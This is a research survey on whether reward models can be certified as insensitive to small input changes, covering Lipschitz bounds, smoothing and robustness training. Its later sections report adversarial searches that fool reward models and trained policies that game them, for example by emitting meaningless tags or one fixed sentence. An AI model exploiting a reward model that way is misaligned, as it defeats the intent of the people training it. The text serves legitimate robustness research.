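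One way to keep the boxes small is to replace words only with synonyms from a short list. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite several methods of this kind, including some for transformer classifiers. Another method passes every text with one replacement through the network's first layers, then draws a box around the results. A text of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 70 symbols has 69,000 such variants. Neither approach handles insertions or deletions, because a box has a fixed number of dimensions.

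### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. For example, the distance between "cat" and "cart" is 1. It works for texts of different lengths and applies only to actual texts, so it includes no impossible inputs, but it ignores meaning. The distance between "safe" and "unsafe" is only 2, though a good reward model might need to score them very differently.

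Abad Rocamora and colleagues were the first to bound a text classifier's Lipschitz constant in this distance. In their convolutional classifiers, each layer combines the vectors at q neighbouring positions, and the network finally sums the results over the whole text. The layers between input and output work with vectors instead of characters, so the proof needs an edit distance for sequences of vectors. They use ERP, which adds the distance between the old and new vectors for each replacement, and the vector's norm for each insertion or deletion.

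Each layer then has its own constant. For the embedding, M(E) is either the length of the longest embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger. For a convolution, M(K) is the sum of the norms of its q weight matrices, because each input vector affects q outputs. Adding up the final vectors has constant 1 by the triangle inequality. If g is the margin between two classes with output weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, then for texts P and Q

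$$|g(P)-g(Q)|\le\|w_1-w_2\|\;M(K_1)\cdots M(K_l)\;M(E)\;d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(P,Q).$$

The norm on the output weights is the dual of the norm on the layers. If the constant is 2 and the margin is 5, two edits cannot change the predicted class. The paper divides the margin by the constant and rounds down to a whole number of edits, so when the division is exact, that many edits could produce a tie.

This is a product bound, so it would be loose for an ordinary network. LipsLev, the training method Luo and colleagues describe, divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1. On AG-News, a collection of news articles in four topics, 38.80 percent of test articles were correctly classified with a certificate for one edit and 13.93 percent with a certificate for two. The two-edit certificates are valid, but the classifier loses too much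 accuracy to obtain them, since a classifier that always gave the same topic would score about 25 percent at any distance because the topics are equally common.

The proof would also cover a convolutional reward model, with ‖w‖ in place of ‖w₁ − w₂‖. It doesn't extend to the usual transformer design, because one inserted token can change all the later hidden states, including the last one, which determines the score. Attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.

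### Which reward models can have certificates

The feasibility of a certificate depends mainly on the size of the reward model and the kind of input it scores.

| Reward model | Distance | Feasible certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Small network for states and actions | Change in positions, velocities and actions | Exact constants in small regions, upper bounds in larger ones |
| Convolutional text model | Character edits | One or two edits, judging by classifiers |
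| Linear head of a language model | Change in the hidden state | Exact constant |
| Whole language model | Edits, or change in the embeddings | Complete checks of short lists of edits, or bounds for a noisy, averaged score |

Small reward models for control are the most promising case. Shi and colleagues computed tight bounds over small boxes of inputs for networks including one the size of the reward models Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots. That network wasn't a trained reward model, but the method doesn't depend on what the output means.

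If the inputs are in metres and radians per second, a plain norm treats a change of one centimetre as equal to a change of 0.01 radians per second, so the inputs should be scaled before measuring distance. The Bradley-Terry model compares total rewards over a clip. If a clip has T steps and each step's input moves by δ, the total can change by up to TLδ, where L is the reward model's Lipschitz bound. For two 30-step clips with L = 0.5 and a margin of 1.2 between their totals, the certified radius is 1.2/(30 × 0.5) = 0.08 per step if only one clip changes.

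An October 2026 search limited to one preprint archive found no certified bound on how the score of a full-size language reward model responds to changes in the input. Existing results for transformers suggest that a useful bound is still far off. The most tightly constrained language model that Newhouse and colleagues trained on internet text, which already predicted text poorly, had a bound of 10 in the root-mean-square norm. With hidden states of 1,024 entries, a reward head of length 1 would multiply that bound by 32, so a margin of 1.2 would certify a radius of 1.2/320, or about 0.004. Replacing a single token can move the input much further than that, since two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are 1.4 apart, almost 400 times the certified radius.

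If the permitted edits form a finite list, one can score every edited text instead of computing a Lipschitz bound. A response of 500 tokens with ten permitted synonyms for each has 5,000 variants with one replacement. Scoring them all is manageable even for a large model, and the scores include the rounding errors of the machine that ran it. Allowing two replacements adds about 12 million variants, so the method quickly becomes impractical as the number of replacements grows. Tests with reworded inputs, such as *reWordBench* (2025), measure sensitivity to selected changes but don't cover every permitted one.

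Randomized smoothing could give a reward model of any size a certified Lipschitz constant, but the constant would apply to an averaged score instead of the original one. Suppose we limit the scores to an interval of width R, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to the token embeddings, and average the scores over the noise. A result that Brau and colleagues state for smoothed classifiers implies that this average has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4R/s, which is 40 for R = 10 and s = 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 runs of the reward model for each response are enough to estimate its average to within 0.16 with 99 percent confidence. The averaged score may be much less accurate than the original because the noisy embeddings don't correspond to any text.

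*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers formal certificates for language models whose prompts vary at random without changing in meaning. These certificates might help assess how a model handles ordinary users' typing. But training pushes a policy toward the variations that raise its score, so random variation is a poor approximation of the variations training will produce.

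### Measured constants

Some papers measure Lipschitz constants for rewards without certifying them. Zhang and colleagues did this for four image reward functions. A diffusion model generates an image in steps, and at each step one can compute its current prediction of the finished image. They rescaled all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Then, for each pair of steps, they divided the change in reward by the distance between the two predictions in the model's latent space, a compressed representation of images.

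| Reward function | Median ratio | 99th percentile | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.000206 | 0.000981 | 0.002536 |
| ImageReward | 0.000111 | 0.000940 | 0.002461 |
| HPSv2 | 0.000155 | 0.000725 | 0.002483 |
| PickScore | 0.000191 | 0.000870 | 0.001809 |

Zhang and colleagues estimate each constant as the largest of 156,800 ratios and conclude that Lipschitz continuity is a universal property of such reward functions. These estimates are only lower bounds on the constants. All the pairs lie on paths the generator takes towards ordinary images, and an optimizer may leave those paths.

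The numbers also look small partly because of the units. At a rate of 0.002536, the Aesthetic Score would go from 0 to 1, its whole range, over a distance of 394. The score doesn't depend on the prompt, so two images less than 394 apart with scores of 0 and 1 would prove that the constant is larger.

Scoring every step takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues scored three steps per image and estimated the others by interpolation. Interpolation works best if the reward changes smoothly, which is why they measured the ratios. The estimates had cosine similarities of only 0.45 to 0.49 with the actual scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement in direction. They were still good enough to improve training, but small measured ratios evidently don't guarantee accurate interpolation.

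In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to write code for control tasks that adds useful quantities, such as distance from the goal, to a robot's state. They measured how steeply the reward varied with each quantity along recorded trajectories and gave the results to the language model so it could improve its code.

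These ratios aren't lower bounds on the reward's Lipschitz constant, because each one divides by the change in a single coordinate. If the reward equals the second coordinate, its constant is 1. But between the states (0, 0) and (0.001, 1), the reward changes by 1 while the first coordinate changes by 0.001, a ratio of 1,000. Such a large ratio can be a useful warning that the first coordinate predicts the reward badly, which is how Wang, Qu and colleagues use it. For tasks with sudden rewards, they also suggest the product of the value network's layer norms. If the norms are correct, this product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the value network, which predicts future reward, but not on that of the reward itself.

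### Certificates for a policy's total reward

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) certifies the total reward that a policy earns when an attacker alters its observations or actions. The method, ReCePS, takes the reward function as given and covers attacks on the policy network, so the certificate doesn't limit how much a learned reward model's score changes between similar inputs.

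ReCePS adds Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy chooses an action. An attacker who alters the observations slightly can then shift the distribution of noisy observations only slightly, so the expected total reward can't fall far. Suppose the total lies between 0 and 100, the noise has standard deviation 0.2, and the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a combined ℓ2 length of at most 0.1. The attack can move at most about 20 percent of the probability, so the expected total falls by at most 20.

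Mu and colleagues get tighter bounds by also using the total rewards from sampled episodes. They find the lowest expected reward among all distributions within a set divergence of the unattacked one, by solving a convex problem with two unknowns. They use Hoeffding's inequality to account for sampling error, so the bound holds with a chosen confidence instead of certainty. The method also covers attacks that replace a limited number of actions. In their experiments, an earlier method based on Lipschitz continuity gave weaker bounds.

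A learned reward model could supply the rewards in this calculation. The certificate would then bound the policy's expected score under attack, including any points that result from the reward model's errors.

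## Whether low sensitivity makes a reward model more reliable

A proof that a reward model's scores are stable limits their errors on responses close to ones whose quality people have already judged, provided that the true reward is stable there too. If the true reward changes sharply between two nearby responses, a stable score must be wrong for at least one of them.

### Errors near known examples

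Suppose the score r(z) of a response z is within e of its true reward r\*(z), and another response y is at a distance d from z. Between z and y the score changes by at most Ld, and the true reward changes by at most L\*d, where L\* is its Lipschitz constant. The error at y therefore satisfies

$$|r(y)-r^*(y)|\le e+(L+L^*)\,d .$$

For e = 0.1, L = 5, L\* = 1 and d = 0.5, the bound is 3.1, and the reward model's own slope contributes 2.5 of that. Halving L would lower the bound to 1.85. Even with L = 0, the bound would be 0.6, because the true reward can still change.

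When a reward model ranks two responses that are each within 0.5 of a judged example, the margin between their scores can be wrong by up to 6.2. The higher-scoring response is certain to be better only if the margin exceeds 6.2, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.8 percent.

Even e is hard to measure, because people compare responses rather than report true rewards. Near an even split, an error of 0.1 in the margin changes the predicted preference by 2.5 percentage points. Measuring a preference that precisely takes about 1,500 comparisons of the same pair.

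Judged pairs give only lower bounds on L\*, so we have to assume an upper bound. If we measure distance in edits and true rewards lie between 0 and 10, then L\* is at most 10, since two different texts are at least one edit apart. But with L\* set to 10, the bound allows an error as large as the whole range after one edit. Ackermann and colleagues concede that in reasoning tasks one could argue that only a unique answer in a specific format deserves any reward. They suggest measuring distance in a space that captures meaning, such as a language model's hidden states. But if two texts of different quality share a hidden state, no finite L\* exists.

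The bound also requires a judged example near every response that the policy might produce. By volume, covering a ball of radius R in n dimensions takes at least $(R/d)^n$ balls of radius d. For a robot's reward model with 20 inputs in a ball of radius 1, putting every point within 0.5 of a judged example takes about a million examples, and the error bound is still 3.1. Lowering the bound to 1 requires a distance of 0.15 and about 3 × 10¹⁶ examples. With 4,096 dimensions, even a distance of 0.5 requires about 10¹²³³ examples.

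Real responses occupy only a small part of that space. Hong and colleagues found that a reward model's hidden states had an effective rank of about 23 on the training data, which means they vary mainly in roughly 23 directions. If we treat 23 as the dimension, covering a ball with balls of half its radius, each centered on an example, takes at least 8 million examples. That is about 50 times the number of responses in the training set. The comparison is crude, but it probably underestimates how many examples are needed, because the effective rank rose to about 34 on an unfamiliar benchmark.

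The inequality permits almost any error on inputs far from every example, and reward models do make large errors on such inputs. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that meaningless text can outscore good reference answers on a top-ranked reward model.

### Errors that a flat score cannot avoid

Now take two responses at a distance d whose true rewards differ by D. The scores of an L-Lipschitz reward model differ by at most Ld, so the errors on the two responses differ by at least D − Ld. The error on at least one of them is therefore no smaller than

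$$\frac{D-Ld}{2}.$$

For D = 4, L = 10 and d = 0.1, the scores can be at most 1 apart, so at least one score must be off by 1.5 or more. If the true rewards are 4 and 0, the best the model can do is score the responses 2.5 and 1.5. Lowering L increases the minimum error. At L = 0 the model is perfectly stable but useless, because it gives every response the same score.

Even with this error, the better response can still score 1 point higher, but the predicted preference for it is then 73 percent when it should be 98. That underconfidence can lead to a wrong choice in training. If a flaw lowers the score by only 1 point and the flashy style that comes with it raises the score by 2, the policy learns the flawed answer. A penalty of 4 points would have prevented this.

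The same pair shows that L\* is at least 40. With e = 0.1, the earlier bound on the error at a distance of 0.1 is then at least 5.1. The reward model's slope contributes only 1 of that, so reducing that slope hardly improves the guarantee when the true reward is steep.

A score that is too steep has a cost as well, which Ackermann and colleagues express in terms of the Bradley-Terry loss. If a fraction P of the policy's response pairs lie within δ of each other but differ in score by more than K, with K above L\*δ, the reward model's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

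$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L^*\delta)\big)^2P .$$

For K = 3 and L\*δ = 1, the reward model predicts a preference of at least 95 percent when the true preference is at most 73 percent. Each such pair adds at least 0.098 to the loss. A certified constant of at most K/δ would prove that no such pairs exist, which is probably the best reason to want one.

However, a single constant for all directions can't distinguish changes that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't. Let c stand for correctness and f for formatting, and suppose the true reward is 4c. A reward model that computes 4c is perfect and one that computes 4f is worthless, but both have an ℓ2 constant of 4. We can distinguish them by bounding only the derivative with respect to f, which is 0 for the first model and 4 for the second. DeepJ computes bounds of this kind for haze and rotation, but nobody has a comparable coordinate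 for the formatting of a text.

### Low variance and slow training

A flat score can also slow down training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores of a policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

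$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. When the policy's usual responses all score about the same, the gradient used to update the policy is small. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which real training doesn't have.

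Reward variance isn't the quantity that a Lipschitz certificate bounds, but the certificate does cap it. The variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent responses, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)\le\tfrac12L^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(y,y')^2\big].$$

If the Lipschitz constant L is 0.1 and the responses are all about 1 apart, the variance of the reward is at most 0.005. But a low variance doesn't imply a small L, because a reward model can give nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write and still change sharply near a response the policy almost never writes.

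To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others to imitate its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy. A sixth reward model was the true reward with its scores compressed without changing any ranking. All scores were on a common scale, so the differences in variance don't come from a change of units.

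| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The squeezed reward ranks every pair correctly, but training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, one imitation of the true reward worked better than the true reward. Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on other models' responses had a correlation of −0.51. These correlations come from a handful of models, one of them built to have low variance, so they are weak evidence of how strong the relationship usually is.

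High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the model with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise the most. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because the true reward eventually stalls or falls when the policy exploits an inaccurate score.

### Changes that preserve meaning

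If a change doesn't affect the quality of a response, D is 0 and a flat score has no drawback. *reWordBench* tests ten leading reward models on 28 changes that should preserve the meaning of the text or at least the ranking of two responses. These changes include paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. In one test on mathematical problems, the correct response had always presented its answer in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent.

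The benchmark's team then trained a reward model with an extra penalty,

$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde y$ is an automatic paraphrase of y. The table gives the accuracy on the original pairs and after the changes.

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, changed | Penalized, original | Penalized, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
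| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

In every category, the penalty reduced the accuracy lost to the changes, even those that are nothing like paraphrases, but it also lowered accuracy before the changes. In the safety category, the penalized model was more stable than the unpenalized one but less accurate both before and after the changes. The team suggests that this is because the training data lacks safety examples.

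Each reward model also picked the best of 64 responses. A language model judge preferred the penalized model's picks in up to 59 percent of cases, so the extra stability was useful in practice.

None of this measures a Lipschitz constant. The benchmark counts reversed rankings and doesn't divide the change in score by a distance. The penalty acts on an average over paraphrases of the training responses, not on the worst case. A change can also alter the scores a lot without reversing any ranking, as several of the tested changes did.

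### Searches for the worst edits

An adversarial search comes closer to the worst case. If k edits close a margin of m, the Lipschitz constant per edit is at least m/k. For example, if 50 edits close a margin of 5, the constant is at least 0.1.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran such searches on reward models with three billion parameters. They used 100 prompts, each with one good response and three rejected ones that every model ranked correctly. Each search edited the rejected responses until one of them outscored the good response or the search reached 512 steps. The table shows how often the searches succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of steps, with failures counted as 512.

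| Extra training | Simple edits, such as typos | Token swaps guided by gradients | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Changes in a ball around the embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
| Combination | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

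These results are lower bounds on sensitivity, since a better search might need fewer edits. They count as errors only if the edits didn't improve the rejected response. That is a safe assumption for typos, but a little less safe for dozens of plausible word swaps.

Training in a ball around the token embeddings comes closest to what a local Lipschitz certificate covers. For each example, it takes one gradient step to find a harmful change within a small ℓ2 distance, then trains the model on the result. This helped less than training on simple edits, which suggests that a certificate for such a ball would be rather weak evidence of how the model handles edited text. Paraphrase training also helped only slightly. It had done better on *reWordBench*, where the changes are fixed in advance rather than chosen by a search for ones that still work against the trained model.

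The combination includes simple edits, token swaps, changes to embeddings and inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues trained eight-billion-parameter policies using the resulting reward model and an ordinary one. When training used the stronger of two KL penalties, a language-model judge preferred the policy from the more robust reward model in 46 percent of comparisons and the other policy in 40 percent. Better benchmark accuracy doesn't seem to explain this modest gain, because in the three-billion-parameter version accuracy was slightly lower with the combination, at 62.9 percent against 63.3.

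Most of this extra training penalizes an edit only if it raises the score. A typo may still lower the score steeply, which developers often want. A Lipschitz bound limits both increases and decreases, so it would be stricter than the condition that helped here.

A failed search for inputs that fool a reward model is weak evidence that the model has low sensitivity. Bukharin and colleagues tried TextFooler, an older method that substitutes synonyms, with 50 attempts per prompt. It rarely fooled the large reward models, but a policy they trained fooled the same models consistently. One of these reward models gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, and another gave high scores to responses without punctuation.

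### The spread of hidden states

Hong and colleagues look for the cause of unreliable scores inside the reward model. They argue that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of the hidden states too varied and that the reward model then generalizes poorly. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty on the average score of all the responses in a training batch B:

$$\lambda\Big(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})+r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)\Big)^2 .$$

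The paper describes this as a penalty on outliers, but scores of 100 and −100 in the same batch cancel and incur no penalty. Its gradient formula mistakenly uses each response's own score instead of the batch average, which makes the effect on outliers look more direct than it is. Averaged over random batches, the penalty equals the square of the overall mean score plus a term proportional to the variance of $r_w+r_l$. It therefore discourages differences between prompts in the overall level of their scores, but does not directly limit the margin $r_w-r_l$.

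In the experiments, the hidden states did vary less in length, and the reward models agreed better with a simulated true reward on unfamiliar prompts and responses. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates subtle comparisons from obvious ones, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8 to 55.7 percent but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4 to 81.9 percent. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70 percent.

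The effect on later training was clearer. In a test with a simulated true reward, the true reward of a policy trained on the ordinary reward model stalled halfway through, while it kept rising with the regularized one. In a larger test, responses were 39 percent shorter with the regularized reward model, and the win rate on a standard comparison rose from 8.41 to 9.02 percent. (The 7 percent improvement in the paper's abstract is this gain of 0.61 percentage points in relative terms.)

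The spread of hidden-state lengths isn't a Lipschitz constant or a bound on one, because hidden states of equal length could still give very unstable scores. For example, rotating a hidden state of length 92 by one degree doesn't change its length but moves it by 1.6, which can change the score by up to 1.6 if the linear head has length 1.

### Gradients in the policy's parameters

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and try to keep the policy away from sharp peaks in the score. If J is the policy's average score and φ its parameters, their method maximizes

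$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2 .$$

The second term favours policies whose average score changes little when their parameters change. Computing its gradient exactly would be slow, so the method approximates it by comparing the ordinary gradient at φ with the gradient a small step away.

In a test with written instructions, a three-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of 59.2 percent with the gradient penalty and 52.8 percent with the usual KL penalty. For smaller policies the gain was under two percentage points. The difference was larger on school mathematics problems, where the judge scoring the answers was a small language model. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved 37.5 percent of the problems before training and 1.9 percent after training without a penalty. It solved 55.5 percent after training with the KL penalty and 67.8 percent after training with the gradient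 penalty. In a similar run, a smaller policy trained without a penalty produced answers full of brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly.

This gradient measures how the average score changes with the policy's parameters, whereas a Lipschitz certificate bounds how much the score changes with the reward model's input. Suppose a policy chooses between two neighbouring responses whose scores differ by 10, and picks the first with probability p = σ(φ). The gradient of its average score with respect to φ is then 10p(1 − p). At p = 0.999 this is about 0.01, even though the two scores still differ by 10.

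Ackermann and colleagues connect the two gradients by assuming that responses are continuous, that the policy adds Gaussian noise to them, and that the slope of the score changes at a limited rate. Under those assumptions, a flat maximum for the policy implies that sharp pairs of responses are rare. Language models don't meet the first two assumptions, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theory is. We can learn little about L from the experiments, however.

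### Wrong scores over wide regions

The gradient penalty could even do harm if the score is too high across a wide, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues know of no reward with that property, but Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) may have found examples in *Reward Under Attack*. They tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, usually between 0 and 1.

Rewording a solution changed the scores of two such models by only 0.01 and 0.02 on average. By the standard of meaning-preserving changes, these models are very stable. But inserting a false assumption lowered the score of one of them, from the Skywork family, by only 0.15 on average, and deleting the question lowered the score of the other, from the Qwen family, by only 0.07. If a correct solution deserves 1 and a corrupted one 0, a drop of 0.15 means an error of at least 0.425 on one of the two. (The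 paper's text and its summary table disagree about which model copes better with a swapped question, but both show many missed errors.)

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for sequences of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. For a small Skywork model, 100 such tokens raised the average score on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. They then changed the tokens slightly and measured the volume under the resulting surface of scores, which was 2.2 times as large as for random tokens. They conclude that the peak is wide. The ratio suggests that scores stay high nearby, but it doesn't prove that the peak is wide, because a tall peak also has a larger volume than a low one of the same width. The same search failed on the Qwen model and had little effect on a larger Skywork model.

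Finally, they trained policies on these scores. With the small Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the policy never solved more than about 4 percent of the problems. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and the policy ended up writing just one sentence, in which it said it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mistake, so the reward model had no error to penalize. A policy that always writes the same sentence also has a gradient of zero, so the gradient penalty would not move it away from that sentence.

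Rewording the solutions of the Skywork-trained policy lowered their average score from 0.64 to 0.47, a much larger change than the 0.02 for ordinary solutions, although the 0.02 came from a larger model of the same family. Sensitivity measured on ordinary text can therefore be a poor guide to sensitivity on the text that training produces, and only a bound that also covers those responses would rule this out. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so rewording removed 43 percent of the gain from training. The other 57 percent remained even though nearly all the answers were still wrong, and a lower Lipschitz constant would not have removed an error that was already so stable.
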